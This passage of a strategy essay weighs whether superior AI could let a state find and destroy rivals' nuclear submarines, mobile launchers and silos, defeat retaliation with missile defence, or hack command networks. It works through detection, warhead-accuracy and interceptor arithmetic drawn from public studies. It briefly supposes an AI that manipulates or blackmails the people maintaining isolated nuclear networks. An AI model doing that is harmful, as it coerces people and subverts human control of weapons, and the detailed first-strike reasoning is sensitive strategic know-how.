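A laser can detect a submarine that isn't moving, but only under a clear sky. Cloud covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and almost 80 percent of the time. Pimpale answers that an attacker can wait for good weather. But if ten submarines were in ten places, each with a 50 percent chance of clear sky, all ten would be visible on only about one day in a thousand. The attacker could do better by combining sightings from several days, if it could track each submarine between sightings. Stefanick adds that any object about 10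 metres across would produce a false contact, so a defender could deploy many cheap decoys.

Researchers disagree about how much these technologies could improve. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced sonar and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would make submarines easier to detect, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposite view of quantum sensors, which measure tiny changes in magnetism, gravity and light. It compares them to radar in the Second World War and suggests that they could make stealth worthless. The cube law is a good reason to prefer Sanchez's view of magnetic sensors, at least for searching a whole ocean.

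Pimpale expects AI to combine sonar, magnetometers, radar, lasers and underwater drones, since he doubts that any one sensor would be enough. He points out that much of the necessary work is software, where AI is strongest. He also mentions a long shot, which is to detect the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor gives off. No shielding can block them, but they also pass through detectors, almost always without a trace. Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector uses 50,000 tons of water to catch a few. Pimpale hopes that a quantum effect could make detectors vastly smaller, though nobody knows whether this is physically possible. A superintelligence might discover something of this kind, and a survey of existing sensors can't rule that out.

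### Searching millions of square kilometres

Stefanick works through an example that favours the hunter. Five Russian or Chinese submarines are hiding in 3 million square kilometres of sea. The United States knows which fifth of the area each one is in and sends two attack submarines to each fifth. They detect anything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm, and meet no resistance.

Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and searches a strip 20 kilometres wide, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Two hunters need 1,500 hours, or 63 days, to cover 600,000 square kilometres. They would certainly find a stationary missile submarine in that time, but a moving one may enter water they have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is then 1 − e^(−t/63), which reaches 95 percent after about 190 days. The chance of having found all five submarines by then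 would be only 77 percent, and it would take about 290 days to reach 95 percent.

The search time falls in proportion to the number of hunters, their speed and the width of the strip they search. Ten times as many hunters with ten times the detection range would cut 180 days to about two. A state with robot factories might be able to build that many hunters. Increasing the range tenfold is harder, because the ocean is full of noise from natural sources and shipping, and software can't recover a signal that doesn't reach the microphone.

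An attacker also has to keep tracking each submarine after finding it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, points out that an attacker without exact positions would have to use its limited stock of warheads to cover large areas of ocean. Pimpale says that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 41 square kilometres. An hour after its last sighting, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in 314 square kilometres, so destroying it would take at least eight such weapons. After a day, it would take about 4,400.

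China has about 600 warheads. Even if all of them were that powerful, China could attack ten American submarines this way only if it had seen each one in the previous three hours, and it would have no warheads left for the American silos.

Underwater drones could follow the submarines instead. A small drone soon runs out of energy, so others would have to take over wherever the submarine had gone, which nobody can predict. If drones could signal to one another over 10 kilometres, as Stefanick assumes, covering 10 million square kilometres would take a grid of about 100,000 drones, with many more under repair or in transit. He calls this impractical. Much cheaper production would weaken that objection, but the drones would also have to signal without being heard, and he thinks a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres would probably give them away. If a quiet signal carried only 1 kilometre,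 covering the same area would take 10 million drones.

### The defender's advantages at sea

Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", areas near home that their own ships, aircraft and mines can protect. The defender can search for any vessel that enters a bastion to hunt them. If the defender's sensors would find the hunter at three times the rate at which the hunter would find a missile submarine, the defender has a 75 percent chance of finding the hunter first. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower past friendly sensors, a practice known as delousing.

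Decoys also make submarines harder to find. A Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres. In shallow water, sound loses much of its detail over distance, so a simple recording may be mistaken for a real submarine. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warned in 2023 that improved Chinese and Russian defences were already making it harder for American attack submarines to reach their targets. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was part-way through arguably the most consequential undersea expansion since the Cold War.

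Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. American submarines are safest because they are extremely quiet and can operate in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, while Chinese and Russian submarines depend more on protection. He argues mainly that a navy can use the same new sensors and drones more easily near its own coast than on the far side of the world.

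That argument assumes that the United States, China and Russia improve their technology at roughly the same pace. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about ordinary progress but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design. But the defender could buy decoys, mines and seabed sensors much sooner than new submarines.

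A lead in technology can expose a whole fleet of submarines, as it did in the Cold War. Early Soviet submarines had short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. American microphones on the seabed picked them up there, and quieter American submarines followed them. When longer-range missiles let the Soviet fleet stay near home, the US Navy kept track of it by towing microphones and tapping undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, said of the Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Austin Long and Brendan Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), used this history to argue that hidden nuclear forces have been more vulnerable than theories of deterrence assumed.

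Proponents can fairly cite this as proof that a large navy may be unable to hide its submarines. But the United States had this advantage because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow exits to reach the ocean. Cote (2019) warns against generalising, because survival depends on whose submarines they are, who is looking for them and what technology each side has. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large acoustic advantage over Russia or China. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that the navy could not be highly certain of finding even China's submarines at the start of a crisis.

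### Finding trucks from space

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because radar and cameras can detect them directly. Modern satellite radar can pick out moving trucks at night and through cloud. Pimpale says satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres between passes. If satellites passed every minute, it could travel only about 700 metres. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new tracking network in 2028, and Pimpale thinks a state could build a network with continuous coverage without help from advanced AI.

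The same launcher could drive nearly 7 kilometres during a ten-minute missile flight, so the attacker would have to correct the missile's course on the way or hit the launcher while it was parked.

MacDonald's *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025), on which Pimpale draws, analyses this contest between searching and hiding. When there are few satellites, missile crews can stay in shelters while one is overhead and drive after it passes. More satellites leave them less time to move, and the attacker can add cheap dummy satellites to keep them inside. Once coverage is nearly continuous, timing no longer helps and the defender has to hide the roads. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and opaque cloth blocks cameras. Mountains also block radar from some angles. Jammers and decoy trucks make tracking harder still.

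Pimpale thinks a defender could put most of these measures in place within months, much faster than the attacker could build its satellites. He then imagines the attacker using lasers in orbit to detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, and the defender responding with sealed tunnels or electric launchers. By then the defender has spent a lot of money on fixed tunnels and lost the main advantage of mobile launchers, which is that they can use any suitable road. Some launchers would still survive, however, and deterrence requires only that enough of them do.

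Pimpale thinks an attacker that could start searching before the defender had covered any roads might locate nearly all of the launchers. But a worried government that saw the satellites going up could cover its roads before knowing exactly what the satellites could do.

### What accuracy does to silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so destroying them depends on landing warheads close enough. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead can destroy a silo from up to R metres away, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). When R equals the CEP, the chance is 50 percent, and halving the CEP raises it to 94 percent.

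Accuracy also matters much more than explosive power. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so doubling the accuracy has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Pimpale cites Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who reported in 2017 that several countries had short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of 50 metres, which would let a five-kiloton warhead destroy a hardened silo. Pimpale adds that 0.3 kilotons would be enough with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, and he thinks AI could help long-range missiles reach that accuracy by improving their guidance software.

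Smaller warheads would also kill fewer people. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks very small warheads could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

Better technology therefore threatens silos more clearly than any other part of a nuclear force. But accuracy can't make up for a missile that fails to launch. If one missile in ten fails, no single warhead can have more than a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, so the attacker has to aim two or more at each silo. The defender can also launch missiles from silos faster than any others, so the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive.

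### The arithmetic of destroying everything

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The table shows how the chance of destroying every target changes with the number of targets.

| Chance for each target | All 5 destroyed | All 10 destroyed | All 100 destroyed |
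|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker would need a 99.5 percent chance of destroying each submarine to have a 95 percent chance of destroying all ten. The odds against each target would have to be even better for a hundred mobile launchers, so a large force of cheap launchers can be a strong deterrent even if each one is quite easy to find.

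Skeptics can't rely on this table alone, because one submarine's survival may not be independent of the others'. The submarines in a fleet share a design, a maintenance system and a set of procedures. If AI found a way to recognise that design from space, it could expose every submarine at once. Suppose the new sensor has a 95 percent chance of working against all ten and a 5 percent chance of working against none. Each submarine still has a 5 percent chance of surviving, but the attacker's chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 95 percent.

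Failure would also be far worse if the sensor either works completely or fails completely, because every failure would leave all ten submarines able to fire. A single countermeasure by the defender, such as a recent change in procedures or years of feeding the sensor false data, could hide the whole fleet without the attacker noticing. With independent outcomes, there is about a 32 percent chance that exactly one submarine survives and a 9 percent chance that two or more do, and an attacker with good missile defences might accept that risk.

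A weakness that the submarines share helps an attacker only if the attacker knows it still exists. The attacker could track the submarines for years and check its sensor against other intelligence, but it could not be sure that the submarines would behave the same way in a crisis.

### Whether the problem is too hard to compute

Edward Geist raises a different objection in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, and again with Moon in 2025. An attacker would have to combine data from thousands of sensors into one picture of where everything is. Geist argues that this may be computationally intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even a superintelligence with enormous computers could not finish it.

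The number of ways to match sensor contacts grows rapidly with each scan. Suppose a sensor scans an area three times and records ten contacts each time, and a computer has to match the contacts that belong to the same object. There are 10! ways, about 3.6 million, to match the first scan with the second, and as many to match the second with the third, which makes about 13 trillion combinations. With six scans there are about 6 × 10^32, even before allowing for false alarms and missed detections.

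A computer doesn't have to check every combination, because some methods can rule out most of them. But the general problem of matching three or more scans is what computer scientists call NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves every large NP-hard problem exactly in a reasonable time. Most experts believe that none exists, and if they are right, no AI could find one, however intelligent it was.

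This limit applies only to solving the hardest cases perfectly. An attacker may not face those cases or need a perfect answer. A submarine can't travel 500 kilometres in an hour, so a computer can discard any match between contacts that would require it. Tracking software already uses such shortcuts. If the sensors are good and there are few false contacts, a fast approximate method may find every submarine.

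The defender, however, can deliberately make the problem harder by using decoys that move like submarines, which rule out the easiest shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be excellent on average but miss one submarine in ten, without showing which one. That error rate would be fine for a navy protecting merchant ships but could be disastrous for a state planning a first strike.

According to Stefanick, neither better approximations nor unlimited computing power would keep a tracking system from losing its target if it receives too many false alarms for each real detection. The data would no longer contain enough information to tell real tracks from false ones. A less sensitive detector produces fewer false alarms but misses more submarines.

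The threshold depends on the sensors, the noise and how the submarines behave, so it doesn't show that submarines will always stay hidden. Better sensors could let an attacker cross it. The quality of the sensors therefore matters more to this dispute than the intelligence of the computer that interprets their data. Geist's argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that a smarter machine can always extract the answer from the data it has.

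### Whether hiding only buys time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts much of what skeptics say. It thinks a state is unlikely to defeat nuclear deterrence just by finding and destroying weapons, partly because camouflage and decoys are cheap. But it argues that hiding weapons mainly gains time. A state with good AI can use that time to invent better ways of hiding them, which gains more time, until rapid technological progress slows. A state without comparable AI can't keep up, and its rival eventually overcomes its defences.

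The essay's conclusions therefore differ by country. It argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but little AI of its own, so its position would worsen over time. Countries with only a few warheads would be the easiest to disarm.

This is a better argument for proponents than the claim that AI will suddenly make the oceans transparent, because it doesn't depend on one breakthrough and it explains why the length of the lead matters. Its weak point is the assumption that a defender needs AI as good as the attacker's. Metal mesh, decoy trucks and recordings of submarines are not advanced, so a defender may be able to manage with somewhat worse AI.

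Countries without an AI industry may not be far behind either. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on open-weight models several years behind the frontier, but the best ones in 2026 were only months behind. Open-weight models would help Russia less if China stopped publishing its best models, or if Russia lacked the chips to run enough copies.

The argument also leaves unclear when hidden nuclear forces could be found and destroyed. If the defender's forces can survive for 30 years, its leaders have time to negotiate or build an AI industry, but with only three years, they may decide to act while their weapons still work.

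### Evidence that should move each side

Much of the best evidence is secret. A navy that could follow every enemy submarine would not announce it, so a lack of public breakthroughs should reassure skeptics only a little. Published research can still show what is physically possible. Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar could reliably detect slow, deep submarines without many false alarms. A convincing demonstration of such detection in varied weather, or a magnetic sensor that worked at tens of kilometres, would be strong evidence for the proponents.

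Exercises at sea could test whether drones can keep following a submarine after they find it. Skeptics should change their minds if groups of drones repeatedly followed a modern missile submarine for weeks while its crew used decoys and friendly forces tried to drive the drones off. A single detection would be much weaker evidence. If AI greatly improved sonar software but submarines remained undetectable beyond a few kilometres, proponents should conclude that ocean noise is a limit that intelligence can't easily remove.

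The American satellites due from 2028 will allow a similar test on land. If they can follow a truck among decoys and covered roads for days, mobile launchers are vulnerable. If crews with mesh and a few months' warning can regularly evade them, proponents should lower their estimates, especially if the crews do so with much weaker AI.

Changes in how states deploy their nuclear weapons would also be informative. If Russia or China started keeping launchers on permanent patrol, building long covered roads or sending more submarines to sea, that would show that its government feared for its deterrent, though not that the fear was justified. These changes would also make the deterrent harder to destroy, because an attacker could no longer count on finding most of the weapons at their bases.

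## Missile defence, command networks and the confidence a first strike needs

An attacker that misses some submarines or launchers could still escape retaliation by shooting down their missiles or blocking the order to fire. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike depends on missile defence, because every other part of the attack is likely to miss something.

### Why missiles are hard to stop

A defence can try to hit a long-range missile in three phases of its flight.

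| Phase | Length | What helps the defence | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the missile has not yet released decoys | An interceptor must already be close by |
| Midcourse, while the warhead coasts through space | 20 to 30 minutes | There may be time for several attempts, and one base can protect a large area | Decoys and debris travel alongside the warhead |
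| Terminal, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere | Under a minute | Air resistance strips away light decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

Decoys work well in space because, without air to slow it, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The retaliating state can also hide the real warhead inside a balloon. If the defence can't tell which object is the warhead, it has to shoot at all of them. The retaliating state can use up the defence's interceptors even faster by firing many missiles at once.

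The United States has one system for defending its mainland against intercontinental missiles, made up of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that cost about $70 million each. The plan is to fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, so 44 would be enough for about ten objects. These figures come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study co-chaired by the physicist Laura Grego. It also reports that the interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The tests were scripted, and none involved a salvo.

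Grego and her colleagues asked whether existing or proposed systems could stop one to ten North Korean missiles, and concluded that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the conclusion of an earlier edition published by the society, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

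A single surviving submarine could be harder to defend against than the largest attack in the study. By Pimpale's figures, it might carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or up to 160 in total. But the physicists assessed systems that people had already proposed, so their forecast doesn't rule out a better system designed by AI.

Israel's success against rockets and missiles is weak evidence that such a system is possible. When Iran attacked in April 2024, about 60 ballistic missiles flew on towards their targets, and Israel and its allies stopped 60 to 80 percent of them. About ten hit their targets and did little damage, but ten nuclear warheads landing on cities would have been a catastrophe. The missiles also flew less than half as fast as intercontinental ones.

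### Leakage and the cost-exchange ratio

Suppose a rival fires 300 warheads, and the defence sends two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, both will miss 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so about 12 warheads will get through. With five interceptors per warhead, or 1,500 in all, the defence would have a 91 percent chance of stopping all 300 warheads.

This calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently of one another. In 2017 President Trump cited a 97 percent success rate for American missile defence, a figure that Pimpale traces to this kind of multiplication. Four interceptors with a 55 percent chance each would stop a warhead 96 percent of the time if their failures were independent. But the American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors don't help if they share a design flaw or all chase the same decoy. In the 300-warhead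 example, if the second interceptor always failed when the first did, 60 warheads would get through.

Whether a rich state could buy enough interceptors depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence must spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends on missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defence would need to spend only ten cents for every dollar.

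The example assumes one perfect interceptor per missile and no decoys. With two interceptors for each object, stopping a lone warhead would cost $200,000. If the missile also released four convincing balloon decoys, the defence would have to engage five objects at a cost of $1 million and would lose its advantage. Pimpale suggests using lasers to expose the balloons, since a pulse that pushed a light balloon off course would hardly move a warhead. He considers laser weapons promising but high-risk.

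His forecasts for real interceptors are less favourable than his example. He expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, which is still 30 times the price in the example. (Real intercontinental missiles also cost far more than $1 million.) The next American interceptor will be more expensive than the current one, at more than half a billion dollars each once development is included.

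Pimpale also proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during their boost phase. He puts the total cost at about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. His estimate assumes that launch prices fall from $1,600 to $100 per kilogram and that each interceptor costs about a tenth of what the US government estimated for a similar weapon in 1988. Without those savings, the total would be roughly $250 to $300 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford even the higher figure over several years.

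Salvoes are a more serious problem, because only the interceptors passing nearby can reach a missile in time. Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and that stopping ten launched from the same place takes 100,000. Each extra missile in the salvo would then cost the defending state another $2 billion, even at the low prices he assumes. That is far more than the missile itself would cost, but a state might accept the expense if its first strike had left the rival with only a few missiles and no time to build more. It would have to pay for enough interceptors to stop the largest salvo the rival could still launch, which is easier for a state with a much bigger economy.

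### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence of the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. Moric (2025) explains in *Dome of Delusion* that it is meant to stop missiles from major powers as well as from states like North Korea. *The "Golden Dome"*, a paper for an April 2026 physics meeting, calls this an important departure from American policy, which had long aimed to stop only a few missiles from a minor nuclear state.

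Trump announced in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, with the system due to be operational before he leaves office, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. Winter-Levy mentions a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. The twentyfold difference suggests that the two figures are for different systems. Golden Dome was still under development in 2026, and Pimpale notes that the government had not said how many interceptors it planned to put in space.

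Some supporters of missile defence don't expect it to stop every missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that it deters attacks and gives leaders more time and options in a crisis. A defence could do this and still be far too weak to support a first strike.

Rivals may respond to a missile defence long before it works. The American Physical Society notes that Russia has announced several weapons designed to get around American defences and that China appears to be building hundreds of new silos. It adds that a defence must be nearly perfect to protect people decisively, but affects the arms race immediately.

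The missile defence in Pimpale's plan would take three to five years to build and nobody could hide it, so the rival would be unlikely to leave its submarines in port for the peacetime surprise attack that he considers easiest. He accepts that missile defence fits an open build-up much better than a secret one, so the attacker may have to choose between surprise and missile defence.

### Bombs that don't arrive by missile

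Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it would push rivals towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons, such as smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance or sending them to its ports on uncrewed underwater vehicles. He points out that governments fail to keep out huge quantities of drugs, and that Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself.

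Pimpale considers such vehicles the least credible threat. Nobody has confirmed that Poseidon works, it could reach only coastal targets, and he expects a first strike to destroy most of the submarines that carry it. He takes hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets, more seriously. But they are heavy, so a Russian missile that can carry 16 ordinary warheads can carry only three of them. They also launch on an ordinary rocket, which an interceptor in space could hit.

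His answer to smuggled bombs is weaker. They have serious drawbacks as a deterrent, since a hidden bomb deters nobody until its owner hints that it exists, and the hint would start a search. Finding the bomb could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Still, a government that expected to lose all its missiles might accept those risks, and the attacker could never prove that it had found every bomb. AI would have to be extraordinarily good at searching ports, borders and cities before a leader could ignore the possibility of a hidden bomb.

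### Whether an attacker could silence the order to fire

The other way to prevent retaliation is to attack the victim's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, command posts and links that detect an attack and carry the order to respond. The American network has more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute.

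Much of this is deliberate redundancy. If one radio link fails, others can carry the same order on different frequencies, using different software or no digital technology at all. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and some command posts are aircraft. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of these at about the same time. A flaw shared by many systems would help the attacker a lot, so using different software makes the network safer, even if no program is perfect.

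States also isolate important networks from the internet (air-gapping), and Fearon thinks they should do this much more rigorously as AI improves. Orders to submarines and trucks still have to travel by radio, but he expects strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes, to protect those orders. Malicious software can still reach isolated machines, as Stuxnet did when it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. People also have to maintain isolated networks, and Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail them.

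Silencing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" containing the prime minister's orders, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. An attacker can't know whether those orders are to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that its forces could retaliate even if a strike killed the leadership. The Modern War Institute describes it as semi-automated, passing authority to fire down to lower levels, and says that Russia reportedly still maintains it. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike.

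Arrangements like these make retaliation more certain but also accidental war more likely. If a government fears that AI could cut it off from its forces, it may let lower-ranking officers fire without an order. Winter-Levy therefore worries about AI's effect on nuclear stability even though he expects deterrence to survive.

A successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, since the victim could repair its communication links or find others. That delay could still help the attacker. Pimpale estimates that missiles launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. A few more minutes of confusion might let the attacker destroy the victim's silos before the missiles inside were launched. The delay would help much less against a submarine whose commander can wait for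 days.

Anthropic's Mythos and other models became much better at hacking in 2026, which is a good reason to doubt that an old program is safe just because nobody has yet found a flaw in it. But the models showed this ability on software they could examine and networks they could reach, so it is weak evidence that AI could break into a secret network that is partly offline and has several independent backups. Pimpale, who is more optimistic than most that a first strike could work, thinks AI is unlikely to hack launch-on-warning systems outright, though it might confuse them or make their operators less confident.

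The same AI can help defenders find and repair flaws, so even after breaking in, an attacker might rely on a weakness that the victim had already fixed. The attacker would need continuing access to check, and the victim might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

### An operation nobody can rehearse

Fearon's broadest objection applies even if every part of the attack looks feasible. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it on the real target. Air traffic control is also very complex, he notes, but people can improve it by watching it work every day. He doesn't see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for something that has never happened. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree, and Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear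 weapons were.

Suppose the plan had 1,000 steps that all had to succeed. If each step had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the plan would have a 37 percent chance of working. At 99.99 percent per step, it would have a 90 percent chance. The planners would therefore need to know whether each step failed once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000. To be 95 percent sure that a step failed no more than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need to test it about 30,000 times without a failure.

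The best reply is that planners can add backups, so that few single failures are fatal, and can test the parts separately. AI could make this much cheaper. The American interceptor has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent. A thousand tests would narrow the range to about three percentage points either side of the estimate. They would cost $70 billion at the current price and $3 billion if Pimpale's forecast is right. Testing only the kill vehicle, the part that collides with the warhead, would cost even less. An attacker could also practise tracking its rival's real submarines for years and run millions of simulated wars.

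This reply weakens Fearon's objection but doesn't remove it. The attacker would be testing its interceptors against its own guesses about the rival's decoys, and if those guesses are wrong, running more simulations will only repeat the mistake. Winter-Levy notes that a rival could alter its missile tests to mislead any AI that learned from them. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what the victim has hidden and how it will behave, which the attacker can't resolve by doing more tests of its own equipment.

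The target's allies add to the attacker's uncertainty. Pimpale points out that Britain and France are bound by treaty to defend the United States, so China might have to disarm three nuclear powers at once. It could gamble that Britain and France would stay out, but it couldn't confirm this through engineering tests.

But leaders sometimes act without reliable estimates. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 even though many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States, partly because they expected their position to get worse. A leader considering a first strike would also compare it with waiting. Suppose he expects to lose ten cities on average if he strikes, and thinks that if he waits, there is a 5 percent chance that his rival will attack first and destroy 100. The expected loss from waiting is then five cities, so he waits. If a crisis raises his estimate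 to 20 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 20 cities and striking looks better, even though the strike plan is no more reliable than before.

Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a planned attack outside a crisis is unlikely, but that fear on both sides during a crisis is a real danger. There is also some evidence of restraint. Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack, just as it had not used its early atomic monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union would still have had other weapons after losing its silos, so the temptation was much weaker than the one proponents expect AI to create.

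### Two cities or twenty

The confidence an attacker needs depends on how much damage it would accept. The table shows how many of a rival's 300 warheads would land, on average, after a first strike and missile defence.

| Share destroyed before launch | No missile defence | Defence stops 80% | Defence stops 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 60 | 12 |
| 90% | 30 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

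Most academic experts on nuclear strategy believe in mutual vulnerability. On this view, a state is still deterred unless it is almost certain it can destroy or stop every enemy warhead, so it hardly matters whether 30 warheads or six would get through. One warhead over a large American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society. Proponents of a decisive advantage would therefore have to show that AI could bring an attacker close to complete success.

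Damage limitation, long American government policy, treats partial success as worthwhile because, as Winter-Levy explains it, losing two cities is hugely different from losing 20. Its supporters also think a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. If they are right, AI could change the balance of power well before it made a disarming strike reliable.

The argument that losing two cities is better than losing 20 is strongest once nuclear war seems unavoidable. In peacetime, the alternative to losing two cities is usually losing none, so a peacetime surprise attack is the hardest kind of first strike to justify as damage limitation. A president might order a strike to save 18 cities from an attack he believed was coming and still refuse to sacrifice two for world dominance.

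AI could change the numbers in the table, but it can't determine which of them a country should accept. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the attacker had a decisive advantage. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to lose "a city or two". Some relevant questions are factual, such as whether a government could keep functioning after losing its largest cities, but these aren't mainly about AI either.

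### Tests, prices and plans to watch

The most informative test of missile defence would be a salvo of intercontinental-range targets, launched without warning and with decoys chosen by an independent team. If the defence repeatedly stopped nearly all the targets, skeptics would have to give up one of their strongest arguments. If interceptors still failed in simple tests after AI had taken over most of the design work, proponents should doubt that missile defence can make up for an imperfect first strike.

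Prices would help show whether the cost-exchange ratio was changing. A $3 million interceptor that worked as well as today's would support Pimpale's argument, as would launch prices near $100 per kilogram. The price of a convincing decoy matters just as much. If AI cut the cost of decoys as quickly as the cost of interceptors, the defence would gain little.

Governments could test their command networks by having their own experts use the best available AI to attack realistic copies of them. Skeptics would have reason to worry if the experts kept breaking in after defenders had spent a year using the same AI to repair the flaws. The results would be secret, but if a government rushed to add backup links or to give junior officers authority to fire, that would suggest the results were alarming.

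Large military exercises could test whether a leader should trust AI. The AI would forecast each exercise's outcome, and the opposing side could try to deceive it. If events to which it gave a 95 percent chance happened about 95 percent of the time, even in kinds of operation that were new to it, Fearon's objection would be much weaker. If the AI was often confident and wrong, proponents should expect a cautious leader to ignore its advice on a first strike.

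No such test can settle the dispute over damage limitation, but both sides could make it easier to follow by stating how many warheads would have to hit the attacker for its advantage to no longer be decisive.

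## Whether military superiority would give political control

A state with far better AI might still be unable to stop a rival from destroying some of its cities, but it could try to get its way through threats, money or small wars. If it could disarm the rival completely, it would then have to turn that power into political control, which the United States has failed to do in several much weaker countries.

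### Bidding with nuclear risk

In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the other even if it cares less about the result. He thinks nuclear weapons turn a serious conflict between major powers into an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk gets its way. A government whose army is losing can still bid, for instance by putting its nuclear forces on alert or firing a single warhead. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares as on which has the better army.

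In a simplified model, a government can give in or stand firm. If it stands firm, there is a chance p of a nuclear war that would do it damage D. Otherwise the other side backs down, and the government wins or keeps something worth V. Standing firm is better on average if (1 − p)V is greater than pD, so the highest risk worth running is V/(V + D).

The table applies this to an American attempt to overthrow Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader. It assumes that Kim values staying in power as much as avoiding nuclear war, and that American leaders value removing him a hundredth as much as avoiding the damage his warheads could do. These numbers are illustrative, but Fearon also thinks it plausible that Kim cares more about keeping power than any other government cares about removing him.

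| Government | Stake (V) | Damage from nuclear war (D) | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| United States, no missile defence | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| United States, defence stops 90% of the damage | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| United States, defence stops 99% of the damage | 1 | 1 | 50% |

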